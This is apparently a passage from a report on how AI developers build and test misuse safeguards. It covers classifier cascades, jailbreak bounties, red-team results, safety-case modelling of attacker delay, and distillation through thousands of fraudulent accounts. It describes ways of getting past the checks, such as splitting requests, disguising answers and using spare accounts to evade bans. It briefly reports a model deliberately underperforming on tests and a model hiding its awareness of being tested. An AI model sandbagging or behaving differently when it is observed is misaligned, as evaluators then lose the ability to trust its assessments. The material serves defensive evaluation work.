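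A model that had not been trained to refuse requests then wrote questions on every topic in the constitution, along with harmful and harmless answers. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and disguised them with known jailbreak techniques. It also had a model invent new attacks. To reduce false positives, it added ordinary harmless questions and answers collected from contractors, not customers. When a new danger appears, the company can edit the rules, generate new examples and retrain.

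The team trained two classifiers. One reads the whole prompt before the model answers, and the other reads only the answer. The first also blocks attempts to set up a code with the model, because a coded answer could get past the second.

The output classifier has to work while the answer is still appearing on the user's screen. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. The system can't take back that decision, so one brief false alarm ruins a harmless answer. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. If s_t is the classifier's estimate after token t, they trained it on

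(1 − ω) · s_t + ω · max(s_1, …, s_t)

and raised ω from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. At the start, the classifier learns from every token, which keeps training stable. By the end, only its highest estimate so far counts, as it will in use, so a single unjustified spike is costly.

In a sample of prompts from people trying to break the system, 14% succeeded against a model with only ordinary refusal training. The input classifier cut this to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%.

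### How well the first version held up

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 red-teamers, people who attack a system so that its owner can find its weaknesses. It recruited them through HackerOne, which organises paid searches for security flaws, and about 183 took an active part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about CBRN weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. An answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Anthropic told the participants how the system worked and which of their answers had passed, which is more than a real attacker would learn.

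Sharma and colleagues estimated the effort from usage logs at about 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. One seemed to, but only because a software error let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had triggered. Many of the better attempts exploited the grading, for example with very long answers that happened to include the right details.

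However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a practical version, limited to chemical weapons, and tested it with automated attacks.

| | Prototype | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | All CBRN | Chemical |
| Attackers | About 183 people | Automated attacks of kinds left out of training |
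| Result | No report answered all ten questions | Blocked over 95% of attacks, against 14% without classifiers |
| Effect on ordinary traffic | About 44% refused | Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points |

The practical version added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The low refusal rate was measured on this version, not on the prototype that people spent thousands of hours attacking. The 0.38% rate is approximate because it represents only 19 of the 5,000 sampled conversations. Refusals rose more on chemistry questions. When the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader rules, the refusal rate on ordinary traffic was about 1.74%.

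Anthropic then opened a chemical-weapons version to the public. Of the 339 people who got past the classifiers on the first of eight questions, four answered all eight. Each of the four needed an estimated 33 hours or more, and the average was 50. Needing that much time is a serious obstacle for an amateur, though a determined group could spend it. Anthropic also warned that the classifiers it deployed with Opus 4 might be easier to break, because they were smaller than these and meant to produce fewer false positives.

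### The 2026 successor

Cunningham and colleagues found a structural weakness in this design. A classifier that sees only the answer can miss harm that is clear only from the question, for instance when the model substitutes harmless words for dangerous ones. Such disguises tend to make the model perform worse. On a test of graduate-level science, two attacks that split up the request and disguised the answer cut Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74% to 49% and 32%, although neither used a disguise that depended on the question. The researchers worried that someone would find an attack that reduced performance less.

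Their remedy was the exchange classifier described at the start, which reads the answer together with the question. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run than the old pair. They then cut the cost, first by putting a smaller classifier in front of the exchange classifier and later by replacing the smaller one with a probe.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Live queries refused |
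|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts to break the final system over about 1,736 hours. After 30 hours of work, they found the only serious weakness, defined as an attack that got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions. No attack got it to answer all eight.

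One discovery is too few to rank the last three systems. At the exchange classifier's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about two discoveries, and even at the oldest system's rate only three or four. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and considerable effort. The reduction in computation is much better established.

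### Why a cheap check comes first

Engineers used two-stage checks long before chatbots. Kramár and colleagues trace the idea to a 2001 system for recognising objects in images, in which a quick test threw out most of the picture and slower tests examined what was left. Suppose the cheap check costs c₁ per request, the costly one costs c₂, and the cheap one passes on a share f of the traffic. The average cost is then

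c₁ + f · c₂

In the third system in the table, the small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one and passes about 10% of traffic on to it. The average is 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The small classifier accounts for about three-quarters of that, so the obvious next step was to reduce the compute used by the first check. A probe uses almost none, and Anthropic's passes on only about 5.5% of traffic.

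The same arrangement produces fewer false positives than using the probe alone. If Anthropic refused every query the probe flagged, it would turn away about one in eighteen. Instead, the classifier checks each flagged query, and the system adds 55% of the probe's score to 45% of the classifier's and refuses only if the total is too high. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, so more than 99% of the flagged queries still got through. A query the probe flags by mistake usually just takes a little more computing.

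Because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers the second check, the company can set the first stage's threshold low and catch more attacks. A low threshold is important because attacks that the first stage misses never reach the second.

The cascade deserves less credit for the fall in refusals since 2025. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% of queries with the original study's 0.38% of conversations, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Their rebuilt version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%. Adding the small classifier to the exchange classifier barely changed the refusal rate, and the final system refuses slightly more than either of the two earlier versions.

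Google's cascade for Gemini uses the same design. *Exstill* reports that the probe passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller Google model, and that the two together do better than Flash alone and cost a small fraction as much. The Google team's hardest problem was getting probes that worked on short inputs to work on long ones.

OpenAI's first check looks for a subject, whereas Anthropic's looks for an attack. Every biology student's homework therefore goes on to OpenAI's second check, which has to do more of the sorting. For cybersecurity, OpenAI set the first check to catch at least 90% of relevant content. It tested the second on deliberately difficult examples:

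| | Harmful or high-risk cases caught | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Model's answers | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Three out of four flags on answers were wrong, which OpenAI says it accepted to catch more harmful answers. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases but also far less misuse, so the share of correct flags there could be higher or lower. Either stage can also miss a harmful answer. If the 90% and 88.8% rates held for the same traffic and the mistakes were independent, the two stages together would catch about 80% of harmful answers.

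Red-teamers who spent 1,375 hours attacking the second check found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK's AI Security Institute found one in about ten hours, though it needed up to 200 tries per prompt. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex anyway, arguing that the other safeguards would still apply. Account enforcement helps here because a user who sends a dangerous request 200 times gives OpenAI many chances to notice.

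### Can anyone tell when a model crosses the line?

This approach depends on tests of dangerous abilities, and the tests are poor. OpenAI used three for GPT-5.3-Codex and listed the faults of each. The first consists of self-contained hacking puzzles, the second covers only web applications, and the third simulates networks that nobody is defending. OpenAI considers passing all three necessary for the High level, but not proof of it. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three but solved none of the multi-stage scenarios that the security firm Irregular gave it under realistic constraints.

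Tests can also underestimate a model. OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because users may later find better ways to draw them out. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately did badly on questions about subjects such as biology and chemistry. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch objected that the framework doesn't commit the company to much, because it includes hardly anything about the tests or how sure OpenAI has to be that its safeguards work.

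Anthropic and OpenAI apply safeguards before they are sure a model needs them. Neither claimed to have shown that Opus 4 or GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold for dangerous capabilities, only that it couldn't rule this out. The argument for this approach is that unnecessary safeguards do less harm than missing ones. If Anthropic guards a model that didn't need it, some biologists get refusals they shouldn't, and the company spends a little more on computing. If it fails to guard a model that did need it, the model could help someone build a weapon. This argument would have been hard to make early in 2025, when a prototype refused 44% of traffic, but it is fairly easy at 0.05%. Improvements in classifiers therefore strengthen the case for the policy as well as saving money.

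By late 2025, the scores of OpenAI's models on its hacking puzzles had risen from 27% to 76% within a few months. TechInformed reported that the company was likewise preparing for each new model as if it might reach High.

Applying stronger safeguards as a precaution works best for models near the capability threshold. Anthropic still relied on its tests to decide that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could stay under weaker safeguards, and if those tests had missed something, no precaution would have made up for it. Precaution also doesn't determine how strong the safeguards must be. Anthropic says it can't set a numerical target, and interprets its own standard as requiring significant obstacles on the most likely paths to harm.

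OpenAI's 2025 framework called for halting development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, dated 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was Critical. It paused the internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and continued the rest, with automated monitors on every use of the model as an agent. It later released GPT-6 Astra and confirmed in its *Safety overview* that the model had reached Critical. OpenAI planned to limit access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a group of testers at first.

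### Google DeepMind, Meta and the place of request limits

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also ties safeguards to "critical capability levels". Its early-warning tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one.

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, revised in April 2026, provisionally rates a model "high" if it solves at least 75% of any category of simple hacking challenges, with ten tries at each. Meta then holds back deployment until it has run harder tests. For biology, the framework's illustrative standard for release is that the model responds safely to at least 80% of dangerous questions, and to at least 40% when the questions come with typical attacks. Under the 2025 version, Meta would not release a high-risk model and would stop developing a critical-risk one. Now it can release a high-risk model or continue developing a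 critical-risk one if it has shown that its safeguards reduce the risk enough.

Of these companies, Meta gives request limits the clearest role. When it reassesses a model with dangerous hacking abilities, it may count "strict rate limits" as a protection, along with classifiers, abuse monitoring, identity controls and logging. For chemical and biological weapons, it relies on refusals by the model and by systems around it. Neither Anthropic's table of ASL-3 deployment measures nor OpenAI's list of safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex includes a request limit.

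The threat models explain most of this, since rate limits mainly hinder misuse that needs many requests, such as scanning thousands of systems or retrying a jailbreak 200 times. Someone who asks fifty questions about a biological weapon over a month averages fewer than two a day, and a limit low enough to stop them would make the service useless to everyone else.

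## How abuse is simulated to test safeguards and account bans

Real attempts to build a biological weapon are too rare for a company to learn from them whether its safeguards work, and waiting for one would be reckless. Companies therefore pay people to act as attackers, and record figures such as the hours they spend and the jailbreaks they find. It is much harder to estimate from these figures how dangerous releasing the model would be.

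### The UK institute's five steps

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests the safeguards of advanced models before and after release. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from February 2025, recommends that developers follow five steps:

| Step | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| State the requirements | Names the misuse to prevent, the likely attackers and any assumptions |
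| Plan the safeguards | Lists the protections it will use |
| Gather evidence | Uses red teams, fixed sets of test requests and automated attacks, with outsiders running or checking some of the work |
| Plan regular reassessment | Tests again as new jailbreaks appear |
| Decide | Judges whether the evidence and the plan justify relying on the safeguards, ideally with outside review |

The requirements restate rules for users as claims about the system that a red team can prove wrong. For example, "Users may not carry out cyberattacks" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from carrying out cyberattacks". The plan covers bans as well as classifiers. It also includes maintenance, such as retraining a classifier on new jailbreaks, because safeguards weaken as attackers learn.

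After following the five steps, a company still has to decide how much resistance is enough. If testers need 50 hours to break through, for example, it has to judge whether 50 hours would deter a real attacker. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents a method for judging this, which the institute developed with outside researchers.

### From harmful requests to a curve

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to a hypothetical developer. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must show that its AI assistant doesn't raise a given risk above a set limit, which it might express in expected deaths per year.

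Experts on the threat first write a set of requests that an attacker would need answered. Red-teamers then try to get those answers from the assistant with its safeguards on. The developer grades each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the assistant would give without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. It then combines the curves and extends them beyond the period tested.

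When testers get answers matters as much as how many they get. A tester might get an answer every five hours from one system, but get nothing from another for 40 hours, then find a universal jailbreak and collect all 100 answers by the end of the week. A company that stopped testing at 40 hours would wrongly rate the second system as safer. This is one reason to keep testing after release, and Clymer and colleagues want some testers to have months.

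Most of the test's rules favour the attacker, so that any error will overestimate the danger. Testers may reword a request, split it up and combine pieces from several conversations. They may also start with the easiest requests, whereas a real attacker would need the answers in the order the project required. Testers learn the score of each answer they submit, but they can submit only once every few minutes, which stops them from finding the right answer by guessing.

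The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks. During the test, it also retrains after every third success, because testers can work faster than a real attacker. An amateur might be able to use only three answers a day, because the rest of the project takes time, and so might get only three answers before retraining blocks the jailbreak. A tester with no other work to do could put the whole set of requests through the same jailbreak in an afternoon.

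How testers are paid matters, because testers who are bored or have a conflict of interest make safeguards look stronger than they are. Clymer and colleagues suggest paying contractors a wage plus a bonus for success, and paying participants in public contests only for results. They would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest. They also advise against using testers who own shares in the developer, since those testers would profit from a release.

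### Testing account bans separately

In the hypothetical system, repeated suspicious requests lead to a temporary suspension, then a warning and a ban. Know-your-customer checks make it hard to open another account. If the developer enforced these measures during the test, testers would spend much of their time trying to get back in, and the results would depend heavily on which testers happened to get banned and when.

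In the main test, the developer closes no accounts. Instead, it tells testers when it would have banned them and adds time to their scores, which gives them a reason to avoid detection. A second red team estimates how much time to add by trying to get past the identity checks. Experts then adjust the estimate to account for illegal methods that the team can't try. The developer needs to repeat this estimate only when its identity checks change.

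Suppose a tester takes 50 days to get 100 answers and would have been banned ten times. If the second team finds that getting a new account takes ten days, the developer adds 100 days, for a total of 150. Two-thirds of the delay comes from the ban test. If criminals could buy a working account in a day, the total would fall to 60 days, even though the classifiers were just as hard to beat.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that testing each safeguard alone helps locate its weaknesses, while testing them together can reveal problems in how they interact, even when each works properly on its own. In the ban example, an attacker might open ten accounts in advance instead of replacing them one at a time, or use a spare account to learn what triggers a ban. A fixed penalty of ten days per ban would not capture either tactic.

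### From delay to added risk

The "uplift model" of Clymer and colleagues compares the risk in three situations: with no assistant, with an unprotected assistant and with a protected one. In each case, the yearly risk is

a · D · ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a successful one. The function p(t) gives the chance of success for someone who spends time t on an attempt, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to keep going. Only p(t) differs between the three situations. (The equation printed for the case with no assistant uses the curve for the unprotected one, apparently by mistake.)

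The red team's results determine the curve for the protected assistant. If an attacker can use Q answers a day, r answers take r/Q days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards for those r answers takes an extra E(r) days. The model assumes that an attacker who has spent the extra time is in the same position as one who never faced safeguards:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

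At two answers a day, the 100 answers in the example would take 50 days to get from an unprotected assistant. Jailbreaks and bans add 150 days, for a total of 200. Safeguards in this model only delay attackers. The delay reduces risk because many people who would spend 50 days on a project would not spend 200, but it would not stop attackers who never gave up.

Clymer and colleagues give a formula and an interactive calculator, but their text doesn't include success rates for the three situations. The following figures are invented and assume 100 attempts a year:

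| | No assistant | Unprotected assistant | Protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 1% | 3% | 1.4% |
| Successes per year | 1 | 3 | 1.4 |
| Successes added by the assistant | | 2 | 0.4 |

The safeguards prevent 80% of the harm that the assistant would otherwise add. Whether that is enough depends on the developer's limit. If the limit is 0.5 added successes a year, a success rate of 1.4% is within the limit, but a rate of 1.6% would add 0.6 successes and exceed it. Nobody can estimate the success rate of amateur weapon-makers that precisely, and the experts also have to guess how many people try and how long they persist.

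Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is better than no model. That seems right for comparing safeguards. In the example, the model shows that the company should worry about the market in stolen accounts before spending more on classifiers. The model is much less convincing as proof that a product falls just below a limit.

### Can a developer respond within a month?

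A safeguard can fail suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. Clymer and colleagues simulate this by starting misuse attempts at random times and removing the safeguard on a chosen day. Attackers who are partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue as fast as they would with an unprotected assistant.

In the example, risk takes three months to rise past the limit, because even an attacker with a perfect jailbreak has to finish the project. The hypothetical developer promises to fix the problem or restrict access within one month, before risk would pass the limit. The one-month figure is arbitrary, and the simulation assumes that news of a jailbreak doesn't attract more attackers.

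A month would be too long if a jailbreak let someone cause serious damage within days. Clymer and colleagues leave such fast threats as an open problem. Hacking can be one of them, since an attacker who already has a target may need only a working exploit. Anthropic aims for Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, and promises to update its defences quickly if a universal jailbreak becomes public.

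### Who attacks, and what they ask for

The uplift model covers amateurs with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, which leaves out some of the attackers companies now worry about most. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it said it was concerned about well-resourced groups seeking help with dangerous biological research, and about criminals with a financial motive to break its hacking safeguards. These attackers can hire specialists and persist for longer, so a delay that stops an amateur may hardly affect them.

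The model also holds the number of attempts fixed. If the assistant's reputation raised attempts from 100 to 150 in the invented example, a success rate of 1.4% would give 2.1 successes a year. That is 1.1 more than with no assistant, almost three times the earlier increase of 0.4, even though the safeguards would be just as strong. A developer can allow for this by assuming a high number of attempts. Clymer and colleagues admit that some of their assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make them all cautious. But if every assumption is cautious, safe products may fail the test, and people may stop taking its warnings seriously.

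Choosing the test requests cautiously is harder. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, point out that realistic attackers can ask for help with many small tasks that each look harmless. The rules of Clymer and colleagues let testers do this too, but attackers may also take a different route to the same harm, for which the experts wrote no requests. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to legitimate work. If attackers can't get those past the safeguards, they probably can't get the rest past either, but someone has to show that this holds for the threat in question.

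The safety case also depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. In 2025, Clymer and colleagues argued that models didn't seem capable of faking good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reports that Mythos 5, the underlying model, shows significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always mention it. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely to have seriously distorted its assessment of the model's conduct, but expects the problem to grow. If a model refuses more often because a request looks like a test, testing will overstate how reliably it refuses, though this problem affects separate classifiers less.

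### The contests to break Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards for general use. When a classifier flags a request, Fable 5 usually falls back to the less capable Opus 4.8. To test the safeguards against hacking, Anthropic wrote realistic tasks such as exploiting software flaws and creating ransomware. It chose tasks that older Claude models could usually complete, so that a failure would reflect the safeguards rather than a lack of ability.

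In its launch announcement, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty, which rewards outsiders for finding weaknesses, had produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours. According to the system card, those hours came from a public contest on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards. The contest used the same classifier as Fable 5, but its probe, the small first-stage check, was trained for Opus 4.8. A private contest tested Fable 5 itself.

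| Test | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public contest | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two that each worked on one task |
| Private contest | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some multi-step attacks, but no reliable way to complete long ones |
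| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | Completed 5% of short tasks |

The public contest averaged 100 attempts an hour, or one every 36 seconds, which suggests that participants submitted many quick variations. If the private testers worked at that pace, their 2,000 submissions would have taken only 20 hours, though they may have worked more slowly. Anthropic found the private contest so difficult that it continued the contest as hourly paid work to keep participants engaged.

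A test that finds no universal jailbreak in 100,000 attempts can't rule one out. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 3 in 100,000 (with 95% confidence). Users of a large service can make many more than 100,000 attempts, and a user who finds a jailbreak can share it with others.

Anthropic acknowledges that contestants lacked some advantages of real attackers. They couldn't use the model through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, or rewind a conversation after a block. These restrictions depart from the rule that testers should have at least the same resources as attackers. Anthropic's own automated attacker, built on a version of Opus 4.7 that doesn't refuse requests, could rewind and break a task into smaller pieces. It completed 73% of the short tasks against Opus 4.7 and 57% against Opus 4.8, both with their normal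 safeguards, compared with 5% against Fable 5.

Testers who adapted their attacks had more success than those who relied on a list. One outside partner tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks on single harmful requests, and Fable 5 complied with none. UK AISI needed only a few hours to develop a new jailbreak that produced answers to questions of that type. Testing with a fixed list mainly shows whether a company has dealt with publicly known attacks.

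Longer attacks were harder to carry out. Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a Firefox flaw using Opus 4.8 with Fable-style safeguards, but it had developed the attack against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it. 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to create ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers detected the broader pattern of an operation once enough of its parts had appeared. UK AISI warned that its times were interim results from a short test and did not measure how Fable 5 compared with other models.

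Anthropic also ran hacking exercises in which nobody tried to hide the purpose. In one set, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. They did so after an average of 27 turns. The share of attacks caught doesn't show how much useful help an attacker received before the block.

All these tests concern the classifiers and the model. Anthropic's account of them doesn't estimate how long a banned attacker would need to regain access, which made up most of the delay in the earlier example. Anthropic says it aims to make any remaining jailbreaks so slow and costly that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale. Testing whether it has met that goal would require measuring detection and bans together with resistance to jailbreaks. One aim of Anthropic's ongoing *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* for models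 with ASL-3 protections, however, is to test the company's monitoring systems.

### Disputed jailbreaks and outside access

Once a product is public, outsiders and the company can disagree about whether an attack worked. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed a researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5. The company said some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also argued that getting past the model's own refusals doesn't switch off the separate classifiers. Clymer and colleagues propose scoring an answer against what the unprotected model would have produced. This would help settle such disputes, but usually only the company can run the comparison.

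Anthropic later opened a channel on the bug bounty platform HackerOne for reports of hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 and published a draft scale for rating their severity. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after a revision and, according to Anthropic, found both versions extraordinarily strong.

Outside testing before release still depends on the developer's consent. Ticong reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that UK AISI did not get to test Mythos 5.1 in advance, although it had tested Mythos 5.

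### OpenAI's bounties and automated attacks

OpenAI has given UK AISI access that allows something close to the separate tests Clymer and colleagues describe. It switched off some protections and enforcement so that the institute could examine individual parts of its biological safeguards. It also provided versions of its models without some guardrails and showed the testers its safety monitors' written reasoning. A real attacker would have none of this, so failing to break the safeguards under these conditions would be stronger evidence that they work than failing from an ordinary account.

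OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got answers to all five of its biology questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Because the prompt had to avoid moderation, the program tested detection as well as refusal. A tester who needed a different prompt for each question wouldn't qualify for the full reward, though smaller awards were possible for partial success. A patient attacker could use those five prompts just as well as a single one. Clymer and colleagues' curves would count all five answers and the time needed to get them.

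In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent, kept it private and doubled the top reward to $50,000. That is more than the entire budget of the amateur in the uplift model, so someone who found a jailbreak would earn more by reporting it than by selling it to one such person, though they could still earn more by selling it to several. The hypothetical developer in the safety case also buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what an amateur might pay.

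Automated attackers now do much of the searching for jailbreaks. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 A100 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, to look for universal jailbreaks. These hours can't simply replace the human hours in the uplift model, because an outsider searching through an API would hit rate limits and might lose accounts.

When OpenAI learns of a jailbreak, it reproduces the attack, fixes the weakness and tests again. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures measure only the models' own refusals, without classifiers or bans.

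Retesting old attacks shows whether earlier repairs still work, but it can overstate how well a model would resist new ones. Clymer and colleagues advise against training on the red team's prompts except through the public product's routine patching, because the safeguards could otherwise learn the testers' habits. For Astra, OpenAI combined retests of old jailbreaks with new rounds of attacks by its latest automated red-teamers, which better indicates how the model would handle unfamiliar attacks.

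### Trying changes on real traffic

Red teams can measure how often attacks get through, but measuring how often a classifier will block ordinary users requires real requests. A company can run a new classifier on stored conversations or let it score live traffic, recording what it would have blocked without blocking anything. Anthropic used live traffic this way in the month-long trial of its 2026 classifier system described earlier.

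A silent trial measures how much the classifier flags, and people must then review those flags to find out how many are wrong. It gives little information about missed attacks, since nobody reviews the millions of requests that weren't flagged. It also can't show how attackers will adapt, because they don't yet know the classifier exists. Companies can learn some of this by inviting people to attack the classifier before its release. Anthropic did this with one set of classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, offering bounty participants rewards of up to $25,000.

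Developers can also use recorded requests to test the model itself. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra difficult requests from real use and human red-teaming. It reports that Astra handled unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol while refusing fewer harmless ones. Because OpenAI selected difficult cases, the results don't measure how often Astra refuses requests in ordinary use.

A company could test a new rate limit by running it against the timestamps of past requests. Suppose a customer sends 300 requests at once every five minutes, an average of 60 a minute, and the proposed limit is a token bucket that holds 60 requests and refills at one per second. In the replay, 60 requests from each burst pass and 240 fail, so the limit appears to cut off 80% of the customer's use. But the customer's software could hold back the 240 and send one each second. They would all get through within four minutes, and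 the bucket would refill before the next burst. The replay therefore exaggerates the harm to this customer, and it would also exaggerate how much the limit hinders an abuser who is willing to wait.

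## Abuse spread over thousands of accounts, 2025 to 2026

Rate limits multiply with the number of accounts, as the token bucket showed, so a company also has to find and close the extra ones. What a person with many accounts can get out of a model is

number of accounts × average use of each account before it closes

The average use depends on how fast an account sends requests and how long it lasts. Rate limits reduce the speed, detection shortens the account's life, and checks at sign-up reduce the number of accounts. Suppose someone wants 3 million answers, each account can send 1,000 requests a day, and a ready-made account costs $2. (All these figures are invented.)

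| How long an account lasts | Accounts needed | Cost of the accounts | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 100 | $200 | Under 0.01 cents |
| 3 days | 1,000 | $2,000 | 0.07 cents |
| 1 hour | 72,000 | $144,000 | 4.8 cents |

Catching accounts ten times sooner and cutting the limit to a tenth both make the abuser buy ten times as many accounts. But the lower limit affects every honest heavy user, while faster detection affects only the honest users it wrongly flags. The table also shows that closing accounts within a few days achieves little when accounts are this cheap, and it doesn't slow down an abuser who keeps spares.

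### Three laboratories and 24,000 accounts

The largest known cases involve distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. AI companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude without permission, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

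| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Evidence besides network addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grades for other models' answers, and inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to particular researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision, and agents that use tools and operate computers | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
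| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents and the coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

DeepSeek's grading requests made Claude act as a reward model, which scores another model's answers to help train it. DeepSeek also asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, because a student model learns more from the reasoning than from the answer alone. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

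Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories used proxy services that resell access. These services spread requests over many accounts, on Anthropic's API and on other firms' clouds, and replace any account that Anthropic bans. One of them ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 667 per account. An account could send that many in about 13 minutes at 50 requests a minute, or in ten seconds at the 4,000 a minute that Anthropic now allows its lowest standard tier. No request limit loose enough for ordinary businesses would have stopped these campaigns. A monthly spend cap is more of an obstacle. If an exchange cost 5 cents, a $500 cap would allow each account 10,000 exchanges a month, so sending 16 million in one month would take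 1,600 accounts.

Usage varied widely around the average of 667 exchanges per account. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall figure. The differences between individual accounts could be larger still. The total would also be 16 million if 23,000 accounts had sent 100 requests each and the other 1,000 had sent 13,700 each. A company could then close the 23,000 smaller accounts, 96% of the total, almost immediately and still fail to prevent 86% of the exchanges. The number of accounts a company has banned is therefore a poor measure of how much abuse it has prevented.

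### The campaigns grow

According to Reuters, Anthropic told US senators in a letter dated 10 June that operators affiliated with Alibaba had carried out the largest such attack it knew of. Its next public account, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named seven laboratories in September. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, about five times the figure in the letter. The periods covered by the letter and the report only partly overlap, so either the campaign grew a great deal over the summer or Anthropic found more of it.

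Average use per account varied widely between campaigns:

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account | Per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, 10 days in June | 273 | 770,609 | 2,800 | 280 |
| Alibaba, 22 April to 5 June | Almost 25,000 | 28.8 million | 1,150 | 26 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | 270 | 13 |
| Moonshot, one 10-day period | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | 56 | 6 |

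The Zhipu averages assume that all the exchanges Anthropic counted went through the 273 accounts. Someone who occasionally wants help with an email might send six requests a day. But at its peak, Alibaba was sending nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 850 each.

The traffic in the Moonshot row was also harder to recognise by its content. The campaigns disclosed in February were repetitive, with variations on one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times. Anthropic found that by summer Moonshot and DeepSeek were passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude, mostly to its Opus models, and saving the exchanges for training. Those customers thought they were using Kimi or DeepSeek. Their requests didn't follow a template because they came from real people doing their own work.

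Some newer methods need hardly any fraudulent accounts. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, which had passed through intermediaries that logged and sold them. Account limits and bans can do little about transcripts that have already been sold. MiniMax used a shell company to set up its own proxy service, which offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had built it to collect the exchanges of the service's users.

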